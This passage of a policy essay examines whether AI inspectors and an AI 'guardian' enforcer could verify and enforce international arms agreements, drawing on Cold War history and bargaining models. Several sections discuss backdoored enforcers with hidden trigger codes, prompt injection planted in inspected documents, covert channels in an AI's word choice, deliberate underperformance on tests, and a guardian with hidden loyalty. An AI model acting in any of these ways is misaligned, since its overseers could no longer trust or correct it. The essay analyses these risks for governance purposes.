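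Other weapons would be harder to find. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. Old nuclear material is hard to find because a warhead in a tunnel needs very little, whereas a data centre needs electricity, repairs and new chips. Nor can any AI reconstruct production records that nobody kept accurately. The Soviet admission of 1955 would still apply to a government that had hidden warheads before inspection began.

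### False alarms

An AI inspector watching for rare violations would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose it monitors 10,000 sites, 10 of which are breaking the rules. It catches 95 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Innocent sites | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

On average, the system would raise about 109 alarms, of which only 9.5 would be real. A flagged government that denied a violation would be right more than nine times out of ten. The share of real alarms falls as violations become rarer. With only one violator among the 10,000 sites, about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

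If people investigate the alarms, the harm is limited. Inspectors visit 109 sites, find nine or ten violators and clear the rest, though in 1963 the superpowers could not agree on even seven visits a year. If the enforcer responds automatically, it attacks about 100 innocent sites. Forethought's idea of having AI systems bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation would need a far better detector. For 19 alarms in 20 to be real, with the same 10 violators, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent site in 20,000.

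A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same accuracy, it would clear all but one of the innocent sites and still catch nine of the violators. But two AI systems trained on similar data might both mistake the same vaccine factory for a weapons laboratory. A violator would also study the tests and try to look like a vaccine factory. An AI guardian with only minutes to stop an attack might not have time for a second test, so it would need either a much lower error rate or a rule against doing anything irreversible after one alarm.

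### An inspector that forgets

AI could do more about the problem of secrecy. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to build equipment that could check secret material without revealing it. The equipment would measure material from a dismantled warhead behind a barrier and show only a green or red light. The warhead's owner worried that the equipment would reveal the weapon's design, and the inspectors worried that the owner might have rigged the light. They never put the system into regular use.

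An AI inspector would be a more capable version of that machine. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival countries could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to experiment on a country's AI models with full access to their inner workings, so neither country would have to trust a foreign expert with that access. The same approach might work for a shipyard's plans or a laboratory's notebooks. The AI would read everything, report only whether the site complied, and then have its memory erased.

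*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains how this could work for data centres. Equipment at the data centre would compute a short code from each piece of data, called a cryptographic commitment. The code does not reveal the data, but nobody can later produce different data that fit it. To check a piece of work, the inspected country would send the original data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and guarded. Machines there would confirm that the data matched the code, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result.

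The commitments are useless if some data leave by another route. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes tapping every wire that carries information between a group of AI chips and the outside world. An auditor could then demand the original of any past message.

### What both sides would have to check

Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither side could be sure that a chip from the other had no secret circuit. Harack and colleagues prefer to put the checking equipment outside the AI chips, in simpler devices that both sides could make together in older factories. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, describes repeating the calculations on several different kinds of computer and keeping the evidence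 on machines cut off from any network. If a country had tampered with one kind of computer, that kind would give a different answer from the others.

Both governments would also need to know that the inspecting AI was the one they had approved. Before each inspection, they could compute a commitment from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and compare it with the approved version's commitment. They could check its training by rerunning parts of it to see whether they got the same weights. Even an unaltered inspector could be fooled, because the inspected country supplies everything it reads. A laboratory could hide a message in its notebooks that tricks the AI into passing the laboratory, so Scher and Thiergart think models will have to become much better at resisting such manipulation.

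An AI that wrote its report freely could hide secrets in its choice of words, so the parties would probably allow only a few fixed answers. They would also have to agree on the questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. A government that could ask anything might work out a missile's range that way. But if the inspected country knows all the questions in advance, it can prepare for them. Harack and colleagues would let each side keep some of its tests secret, which would make cheating harder but also make spying easier.

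Finally, the parties would have to check that the inspector had erased what it learned. They could fill its memory with random numbers and make the machine read them back, which it could not do if it had kept much else. That works only if they know how much memory the machine has, which again requires inspecting the hardware. For the most sensitive sites, they could crush the machine while both sides watched.

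Governments could still abandon these protections later. Peterson and colleagues favour automatic monitors that reveal nothing to people unless they detect something on a list agreed in advance. They cite ThinThread, an American surveillance programme that kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The government cancelled it shortly before the September 2001 attacks and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. A treaty would make such a change harder, because the other parties would notice if somebody replaced the jointly built equipment.

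### How much of this is ready

Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop. They found that most would need years of research.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected whistleblowers, and interviews with staff | High | Less than 1 year |
| Human inspectors who watch AI tests | High | Less than 1 year |
| AI that reads secret data and releases only a harmless result | Medium | 1–4 years |
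| Proof that the AI tested is the AI in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Formal proof that an AI will stay within set limits | Medium | 3–15 years |
| AI that reliably follows agreed rules, such as refusing to help break treaties | Medium | 1 to perhaps 100 years |

The verification methods that will be ready soonest rely on people, so an inspection system set up in a hurry would look much like earlier ones, with AI helping to sort the evidence.

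Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about verifying rules for data centres than for weapons. They think nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that governments could after about five years of serious effort. Some of the verification equipment outside the chips might take only months to design and install. They think verification of weapons that use AI would be very limited today and still limited in five years. Such weapons move around, and armies guard the details of how they work. A software update could also turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one without changing its appearance, so inspectors would have to keep coming back. These limits matter for a security-only authority because its main task would be to control weapons.

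Engineers began building some of this in 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes pilots that include work on wiping memory and a rack of computers for repeating calculations. In another pilot, a government-funded team will attack the equipment and publish the results, including failures. Such tests matter because methods that work when users are honest can fail when they cheat. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how much of their computing power goes to research that makes AI more capable. They argue that ordinary audits would not withstand the pressure to cheat if the figures were used to slow AI down, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. In their example, a slowdown cuts this research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's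 computing power, so an error of that size could hide some extra research but not a return to full speed.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

### Proving a violation to other governments

Erasing an AI inspector's memory could make violations harder to prove. Suppose the AI reports that a Russian laboratory is making a forbidden virus, the AI's operators then erase its memory, and Russia denies the charge. Other governments could not check what the AI saw, so they would have less evidence to examine than the Security Council had on Iraq in 2003.

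Cryptographic commitments would help by letting the parties repeat the inspection. A second AI from a different builder could examine the same data while delegates from neutral countries watched. If Russia refused to hand over the data, or handed over data that did not match the codes, everyone could see that it had broken the agreement without learning anything about the laboratory. The consultants of 1946 wanted a similarly simple test for atomic plants.

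The test is less simple when equipment fails. Russia could say that a power cut had destroyed the records or that an American technician had sabotaged the tap, and sometimes that would be true. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of leaving routine checks to machines and calling in people when the results are ambiguous. Those people would have to see some of the secrets the machines were protecting, but much less often than Cold War inspectors would have.

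Governments could still dispute evidence from outside the system. Anyone can now use AI to make a convincing satellite photograph, so a guilty government can dismiss a real one as a fake. Cameras that cryptographically sign each image make forgery harder, provided other governments trust whoever built the camera. Governments can also agree that a facility exists but dispute its purpose, as they did with the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A jointly approved AI could settle such a question by reading the design documents, but only if the facility's owner gave it access to them.

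### Inspecting the enforcer

All of this assumes the enforcer is honest. In 1946 the parties would have had to check one another's factories. The founders of an AI enforcer would also have to check that nobody had given it a hidden instruction, such as to ignore any tank column that broadcast a certain code.

They could not rule this out by testing the AI's behaviour, because it would behave perfectly in every test that did not include the code. If the code were a random string of 20 letters, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years.

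Watching the training is more promising. Each founder could keep a complete record of the training, rerun parts of it and confirm that the finished weights came from the agreed data. But a large model learns from trillions of words, and somebody could hide the instruction among them. Only another AI could read that much, and the founders would have to trust that AI too. They can partly avoid this problem if each uses its own AI to examine the joint one. The United States and China would not need to trust each other's AIs, as long as each trusted its own and neither AI found anything.

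Such openness is easier with an enforcer than with a national data centre, because a jointly built system need not contain anyone's secrets. But a government that can study the enforcer in complete detail can also look for ways to fool it, such as disguising troop movements as an exercise. If the founders keep the weights secret to prevent this, they lose the best way to find a hidden instruction. They might use the inspector that forgets here too, letting AI auditors work only inside the neutral data centre and erasing their memories afterwards.

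In 2026, researchers were still practising by deliberately training hidden aims into models and asking others to find them. Auditors who could study a model's training data and internal workings sometimes succeeded. When they found nothing, they could not tell whether the model was free of hidden aims, and nobody had a method that could certify a large model as free of hidden instructions. More capable AI makes the problem harder, because a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly at it. Scher and Thiergart think it may become impossible to rule out such deliberate underperformance in sufficiently advanced systems, and they doubt that the verification methods in their report would withstand a superintelligence.

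The night watchman would also keep improving itself, so its founders would have to repeat the whole examination with every update, each time on a system that was harder to understand than the last. An unarmed inspector, by contrast, could run on the same approved model for years.

### Founding an enforcer and relying on it

An unarmed AI inspector would make an agreement easier to reach if governments built and tested the equipment first. They could accept much closer inspection if it exposed fewer secrets, and they could correct most of the inspector's mistakes because people would decide how to act on its reports. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its official dialogue on AI with China to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity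 to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Preparing these measures doesn't commit either government to a treaty, but if they wait for a crisis, they will have to rely on interviews, visits and their own spies.

Verification would be a bigger obstacle to setting up a guardian than it was to setting up the Atomic Development Authority in 1946, because a government that misjudged the Authority would still have had its army. No method available in 2026 could give the founders the assurance they would need, and the methods work least well on the kind of system they would have to check. The problem would be smaller for a machine force, because the council's members could stop using it if they became suspicious, as long as it still obeyed them.

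Once running, a trustworthy guardian would make hidden weapons less dangerous, but it would attack in response to false alarms unless its mandate required it to wait for confirmation. An inspector can raise many false alarms without serious harm, but it could not protect anyone from the weapons it missed.

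## Whether an AI enforcer could escape the great powers' veto

A great power accused on good evidence may still be able to block enforcement, either by voting it down (the legal veto) or by making it too dangerous to attempt (the veto by force). A treaty can abolish the legal veto by leaving it out. To overcome the veto by force, an AI enforcer would have to be able to defeat a country with nuclear weapons, and that country would have to let somebody build the enforcer.

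### Why the UN Charter has a veto

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a permanent member of the Security Council must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement of a dispute to which that member is a party. It may still vote when the Council decides on sanctions or force. The Council can therefore recommend over a great power's objection that it negotiate, but cannot lawfully order an attack on it without its consent.

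Smaller countries objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. The four governments that called the conference replied that the permanent members would carry most of the burden of keeping the peace, and that nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had not accepted. Edward Stettinius, the American Secretary of State, told President Truman that if a permanent member turned to aggression, a major war would follow whatever the voting rules were. The drafters thus treated the legal veto as an acknowledgment that these powers could already block enforcement by force. Without it, the Council might have ordered action that led to a world war in order to stop a smaller one. They also included the veto because neither Stalin nor the US Senate was likely to accept a Charter without it.

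The Korean War soon showed that a government with no legal veto could still use force to block UN action. In June 1950 the Security Council was able to ask members to defend South Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it. That autumn China sent its army to help North Korea. The government in Beijing had no seat on the Council and so could not veto anything, and the General Assembly condemned it as an aggressor. But Truman would not attack China itself, partly for fear of war with the Soviet Union, and the fighting ended in 1953 close to where it had begun.

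In 1956, Britain and France vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for restraint and attacked Egypt. They accepted a ceasefire about a week later, mainly because the United States refused to support the pound.

### Schelling on policing a great power

The disarmament planners of the early 1960s hoped to solve the problem by weakening the great powers and strengthening the United Nations. The U.S. government's *Freedom From War* (1961) argued that nations would not give up their means of self-protection unless they had another way to protect their interests, so a UN Peace Force would have to grow as national armies shrank. According to Bloomfield's *Foreword*, Secretary of State Christian Herter first stated this idea in early 1960. Bloomfield suspected that its supporters had not fully grasped that it implied a "limited world government" under another name.

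In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Thomas Schelling tried to work out how such a force would fight. He described the great powers of a disarmed world as "industrial (once nuclear) powers". A disarmed United States would still have its engineers, reactors and aircraft factories, and could build bombs again. Schelling did not expect much success in finding an ideal strategy for the force, because finding one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union was hard enough.

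In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) warned that disarmament would not prevent later arms races and might make them more violent. A small lead matters more when both sides have few weapons. A government that hides 20 bombs gains little against a rival with 5,000, but it could dictate terms to a rival with none. Schelling also asked whether a world authority would share the weaknesses of the Western forces of the time. Governments might not believe its threats, an enemy might destroy it in a surprise attack, and its members might be too irresolute "to reach an awful collective decision" when an aggressor took a little at a time.

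The force could try to deter a great power by threatening punishment, such as bombing its cities. But an authority created to save people from nuclear war would then be threatening to kill millions of them, and a government that had seized one border district could reasonably doubt that the authority would carry out the threat. The force could instead be strong enough to defeat the aggressor, but the Allies had needed millions of soldiers to defeat Germany. A smaller force might occupy a country's weapons plants within hours of a violation, provided it was already nearby.

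The choice of bases mattered a good deal. Clark and Sohn, the lawyers who designed a UN force of individual volunteers, wanted its main bases on islands and peninsulas that were easy to defend. Sohn later suggested Trinidad, Madeira, Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Zanzibar and Ceylon. Schelling raised the idea of putting the force inside the large industrial countries. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), an essay that grew out of a study for the American disarmament agency, found this much more practical, because the force would be central to world politics and could not do its job from outlying bases. But soldiers based beside a rocket factory in the Urals would be surrounded by Russians, who could capture them and their weapons. Bloomfield listed the danger of seizure among the issues that might decide whether a world force was possible.

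The force would also need a strategy unless it was purely ceremonial. The 1965 essay takes this point from Schelling and adds that governments would fight over the strategy, since it would shape world politics. Schelling noted that NATO could not openly acknowledge or plan for certain contingencies because they were too sensitive among allies. A world force would have needed plans for invading the countries that paid for it. Schelling also left open who would command it, and mentioned that a distrustful political authority might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. An aggressor could then have timed its attack for the day when the general it preferred to face was in command.

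Some readers of the 1965 essay suggested that states might keep control of the factories and patents needed for war, but use them only on behalf of the world community. The essay rejects this because, if no state is to be able to challenge the force, none can be allowed to cripple it by withholding supplies. The force would then have to control a large part of the world's arms industry as well as an army.

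The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, thinks Schelling exaggerated the danger of a disarmed world. In its reply to him, it argues that great powers would disarm only after accepting that a few nuclear weapons are of little use for defeating armies. They would also have set up enforcement that went beyond the Security Council and promised a swift conventional response, so they would be less tempted to rebuild their arsenals and less alarmed if a rival did. This is plausible if the enforcement works, but the Center assumes there would be a force that could act against a great power, which Schelling found very hard to design.

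### What greater intelligence would solve

An AI guardian would not need a vote before it acted, so members' lack of resolve would not stop it. If a navy occupied one uninhabited reef after another, ambassadors might decide that no single reef was worth a crisis, but a guardian could turn back every landing. Governments would find its threat to do so easy to believe, because it would lose so little by carrying it out.

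The great powers would also have to believe the enforcer's threat of massive punishment, which is less welcome. A machine instructed to destroy a city in reply to an invasion would presumably do it. The founders would surely forbid such reprisals, so the enforcer would need to be able to disarm an attacker instead. Schelling saw some virtue in weapons that could hurt an enemy's population but not destroy its nuclear forces, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first. But an enforcer able to disarm a great power would give any government that distrusted it a reason to use its missiles while it still had them.

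A guardian would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack than a garrison in the Urals, because copies of it could run in many places and its weapons could disable themselves if somebody captured them. But planning its strategy would be harder for the founders than it was for Schelling's generals. NATO could avoid writing down a plan that would embarrass an ally, but the founders would test a guardian on simulated crises, including one over Taiwan, and would see its plan for disarming their own countries.

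### Whether any machine could disarm a nuclear power

Suppose a country has 500 nuclear missiles in submarines, on trucks and in silos, and the guardian has an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, five would get through, and the chance of stopping all 500 would be less than 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the guardian would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one.

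An attack on the country's command system might work better, because it could stop all 500 at once. But governments prepare for that too. A British prime minister leaves sealed letters on the submarines, telling their captains what to do if the government no longer exists.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will leave the nuclear powers as vulnerable to one another as they are now, although it could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his view that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or build a perfect missile defence, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.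 If Fearon is right, an AI enforcer could police everyone except the nuclear powers, the states most able to start a world war.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes more seriously the possibility that a superintelligence might invent a weapon that could break through cyber defences, disable an enemy's command system and defeat its other defences. The article quotes a comparison with the conquistadors and the Aztecs. This comparison is weaker support for an AI enforcer's chances than it seems, because Cortés was also helped by tens of thousands of indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic.

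Rendall and colleagues think that people who speculate about whether an AI enforcer could escape the great powers' veto may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against being confident either way. But it doesn't help a government decide whether to give up its missiles in return for protection, because the government needs to know whether the protection will work.

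The founders could make the guardian's task easier by disarming before it took over. It would then face only hidden or rebuilt weapons, and a country with five secret missiles is a much smaller problem than one with 500. But the great powers would have to voluntarily give up their power to veto by force, as the planners of 1962 had hoped they would.

Even a guardian that could defeat any army would depend on whoever supplied its electricity, chips and weapons. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so whoever controlled the island could slowly weaken the guardian by withholding them.

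The 1965 essay's objection to borrowed factories therefore also applies to AI. If the great powers supply what the guardian needs, they can still stop it from operating by force. They lose that veto if the guardian has its own mines, factories and power stations, and a decisive strategic advantage over all the great powers combined, but the founders then also lose their check on the guardian.

### How the veto moves to the founding

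A great power would still have a chance to stop a guardian before it was running, even if it could never resist it afterward. It could refuse to sign, as Stalin did in 1946. If the others went ahead anyway, it could threaten to wreck the project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a threat of this kind. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project out of fear for their survival. The sabotage might start with covert interference, escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, include missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold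 War. They say it may soon exist between the major powers, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

Critics have questioned whether a rival would carry out the threat. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* tests the theory's premises one at a time. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to either bring down the Communist Party or end China's position as a great power. If China's leaders expected something milder, they would have less reason to risk a war.

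Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Past attacks on nuclear programmes give these doubts some support. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and both continued their programmes. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk war, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was already going through an intelligence explosion.

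The threat may also become less stable over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and suggests that governments could deliberately improve both abilities. But developers have good reason to protect their data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

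These arguments are about national AI projects, but a country outside the founding agreement would have much the same view of a guardian. Suppose the United States and China built one together and Russia refused to join. Russia could probably not build a rival system, but it could find the data centres and fire missiles at them. Because an attack would risk Russia's own destruction, the founders might decide that it was bluffing, or they might decide that it was better to offer concessions for its consent. The threat of a veto by force can therefore give a country a lot of bargaining power even if the attack might fail.

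### A bargaining model

Fearon showed in 1995 how two powers that would both prefer to avoid a war can still fail to agree when one of them is about to become stronger. A small model built on his reasoning shows what a guardian would add.

Suppose that A and B are competing for a prize worth 1, such as influence over the rest of the world, and that a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each of them. Today, each would win a war with probability 0.5. A is ahead in AI, and its chance of winning will soon rise to 0.8.

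If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, A can later expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so A will not settle for less, and B will get at most 0.3. B therefore fights now. The war leaves A with only 0.4 as well, so A would like to promise B more than 0.4 to avoid the war. But nothing would make A keep that promise once A was stronger.

A guardian that divided the prize equally and enforced the division would prevent this war. Each power would get 0.5, however strong A later became.

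But B might fear that the guardian had a hidden instruction to serve A. Let q be the probability B assigns to this, and suppose that a disloyal guardian would leave B with nothing. Accepting the guardian is then worth 0.5 × (1 − q) to B, which is at least 0.4, the value of fighting now, only if q is at most 0.2. If each side would lose 0.3 in a war instead, fighting now is worth only 0.2, and B does at least as well by accepting the guardian as long as q is at most 0.6.

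| What B can expect | War costs each side 0.1 | War costs each side 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| From fighting now | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| From settling later, at most | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| From an honest guardian | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest q at which the guardian is no worse than war | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the odds of winning are even today and the division is equal, q can be at most twice each side's cost of war. The governments most afraid of war would therefore accept the least trustworthy guardians, which is a good reason not to found one during a crisis. These governments may also have the least need for a guardian. When war costs each side 0.3, B could get as much as 0.5 by waiting, so it has no reason to fight. The shift in power makes war unavoidable only if A's gain in its chance of winning, here 0.3, is greater than the two sides' combined costs.

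If A thinks B will not attack, it can wait and get at least 0.7, more than the guardian would give it. If each side would lose 0.1 from war, A should accept the guardian only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to attack otherwise. The leader's reluctance may be harder to overcome than the follower's suspicion. A country with a lead in AI might make the same calculation Baruch's team made in 1946.

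The model leaves out third countries, such as Russia in the earlier example. It also assumes that both governments know the odds, although Fearon considered private information about military strength another main cause of war. Instead of making promises, A might be able to give B something valuable today that A could not take back. The guardian in the model is either honest or loyal to A, but a real one might pursue its own aims.

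The most important omission may be that a betrayal, which would leave B permanently ruled by a rival, could be much worse for B than getting none of the prize. If B values betrayal at −1, it will accept the guardian only when q is below about 0.07. Auditors in 2026 could not certify that a large model had no hidden instructions, so the founders would have trouble lowering B's suspicion that far.

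### Founding by agreement or by one power

A single country could create an AI enforcer without getting any other country to sign a treaty, and the first project to reach artificial general intelligence might become a world government without planning to. Every other state would lose its veto by force, but the founding country would keep its own for as long as it could retrain the enforcer or switch it off.

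In the model, B would then know that the guardian served A. B would get nothing by accepting it, so B would do better to fight unless a war would do it damage equal to at least half the prize's value. A nuclear war might well do that much damage, and B might give in. But A would be relying on B's fear while B could still do enormous harm.

In the 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union, under threat of war, into accepting an international authority. Truman's government never tried this while the monopoly lasted. A country with a superintelligence might have much more power over its rivals than the United States had then, but if they were close behind, it would have less time to decide how to use that power.

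The leading country could try to calm its rivals by promising restraint, but it would face the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe. To convince its rivals, it might have to let them inspect the guardian and share control of it, which would mean founding the guardian by agreement after all.

Founding by agreement is slower, because every state able to wreck the project can hold out for better terms. Its great advantage is that the founders can examine the guardian's training together, which gives each some reason to lower its estimate of q. They could also hand over power in stages, as the American disarmament plan of 1962 proposed. Each great power might keep its missiles for some years while the guardian dealt with wars between smaller states.

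The founders would learn something from those years, but a guardian with a hidden loyalty would behave well until nobody could resist it. Proceeding in stages also cannot remove what the 1965 essay calls a "transforming juncture", when national forces become too weak to threaten anyone abroad. Each great power loses its ability to stop the process by force at that point, so a government with doubts would have to act just before then, and its rivals would know that.

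The founders could avoid the juncture by letting the great powers keep small nuclear forces that the guardian could not destroy. If Fearon is right about countermeasures, they may have no other choice. Such a guardian would be much easier to found, and it could stop most invasions and search for the weapons of mass destruction that Fearon expects AI to spread. But the United States, Russia and China could still break the rules, as they can now.

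An unarmed inspector would not change the great powers' veto by force, and governments could decide separately whether anyone had a legal veto over its reports. If a council commanded a machine force, the founders could abolish the legal veto, but they might regret it, because a majority could then order the machines to attack a nuclear power they could not defeat. Article 27 was written to prevent such orders.

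Once operating, a guardian could end the great powers' veto by force only if it had a decisive strategic advantage and its own supplies, and that prospect would make the great powers block its founding. In 1945 a great power could sign the UN Charter despite serious doubts because it would be able to block the Security Council later. It could not rely on blocking a guardian after joining one. Agreement between the major powers is the safer way to found a guardian, since an attempt by a single power would give its rivals a reason to attack. But the leading country would have to be willing to give up its lead, and a weaker one would have to believe the AI is honest.
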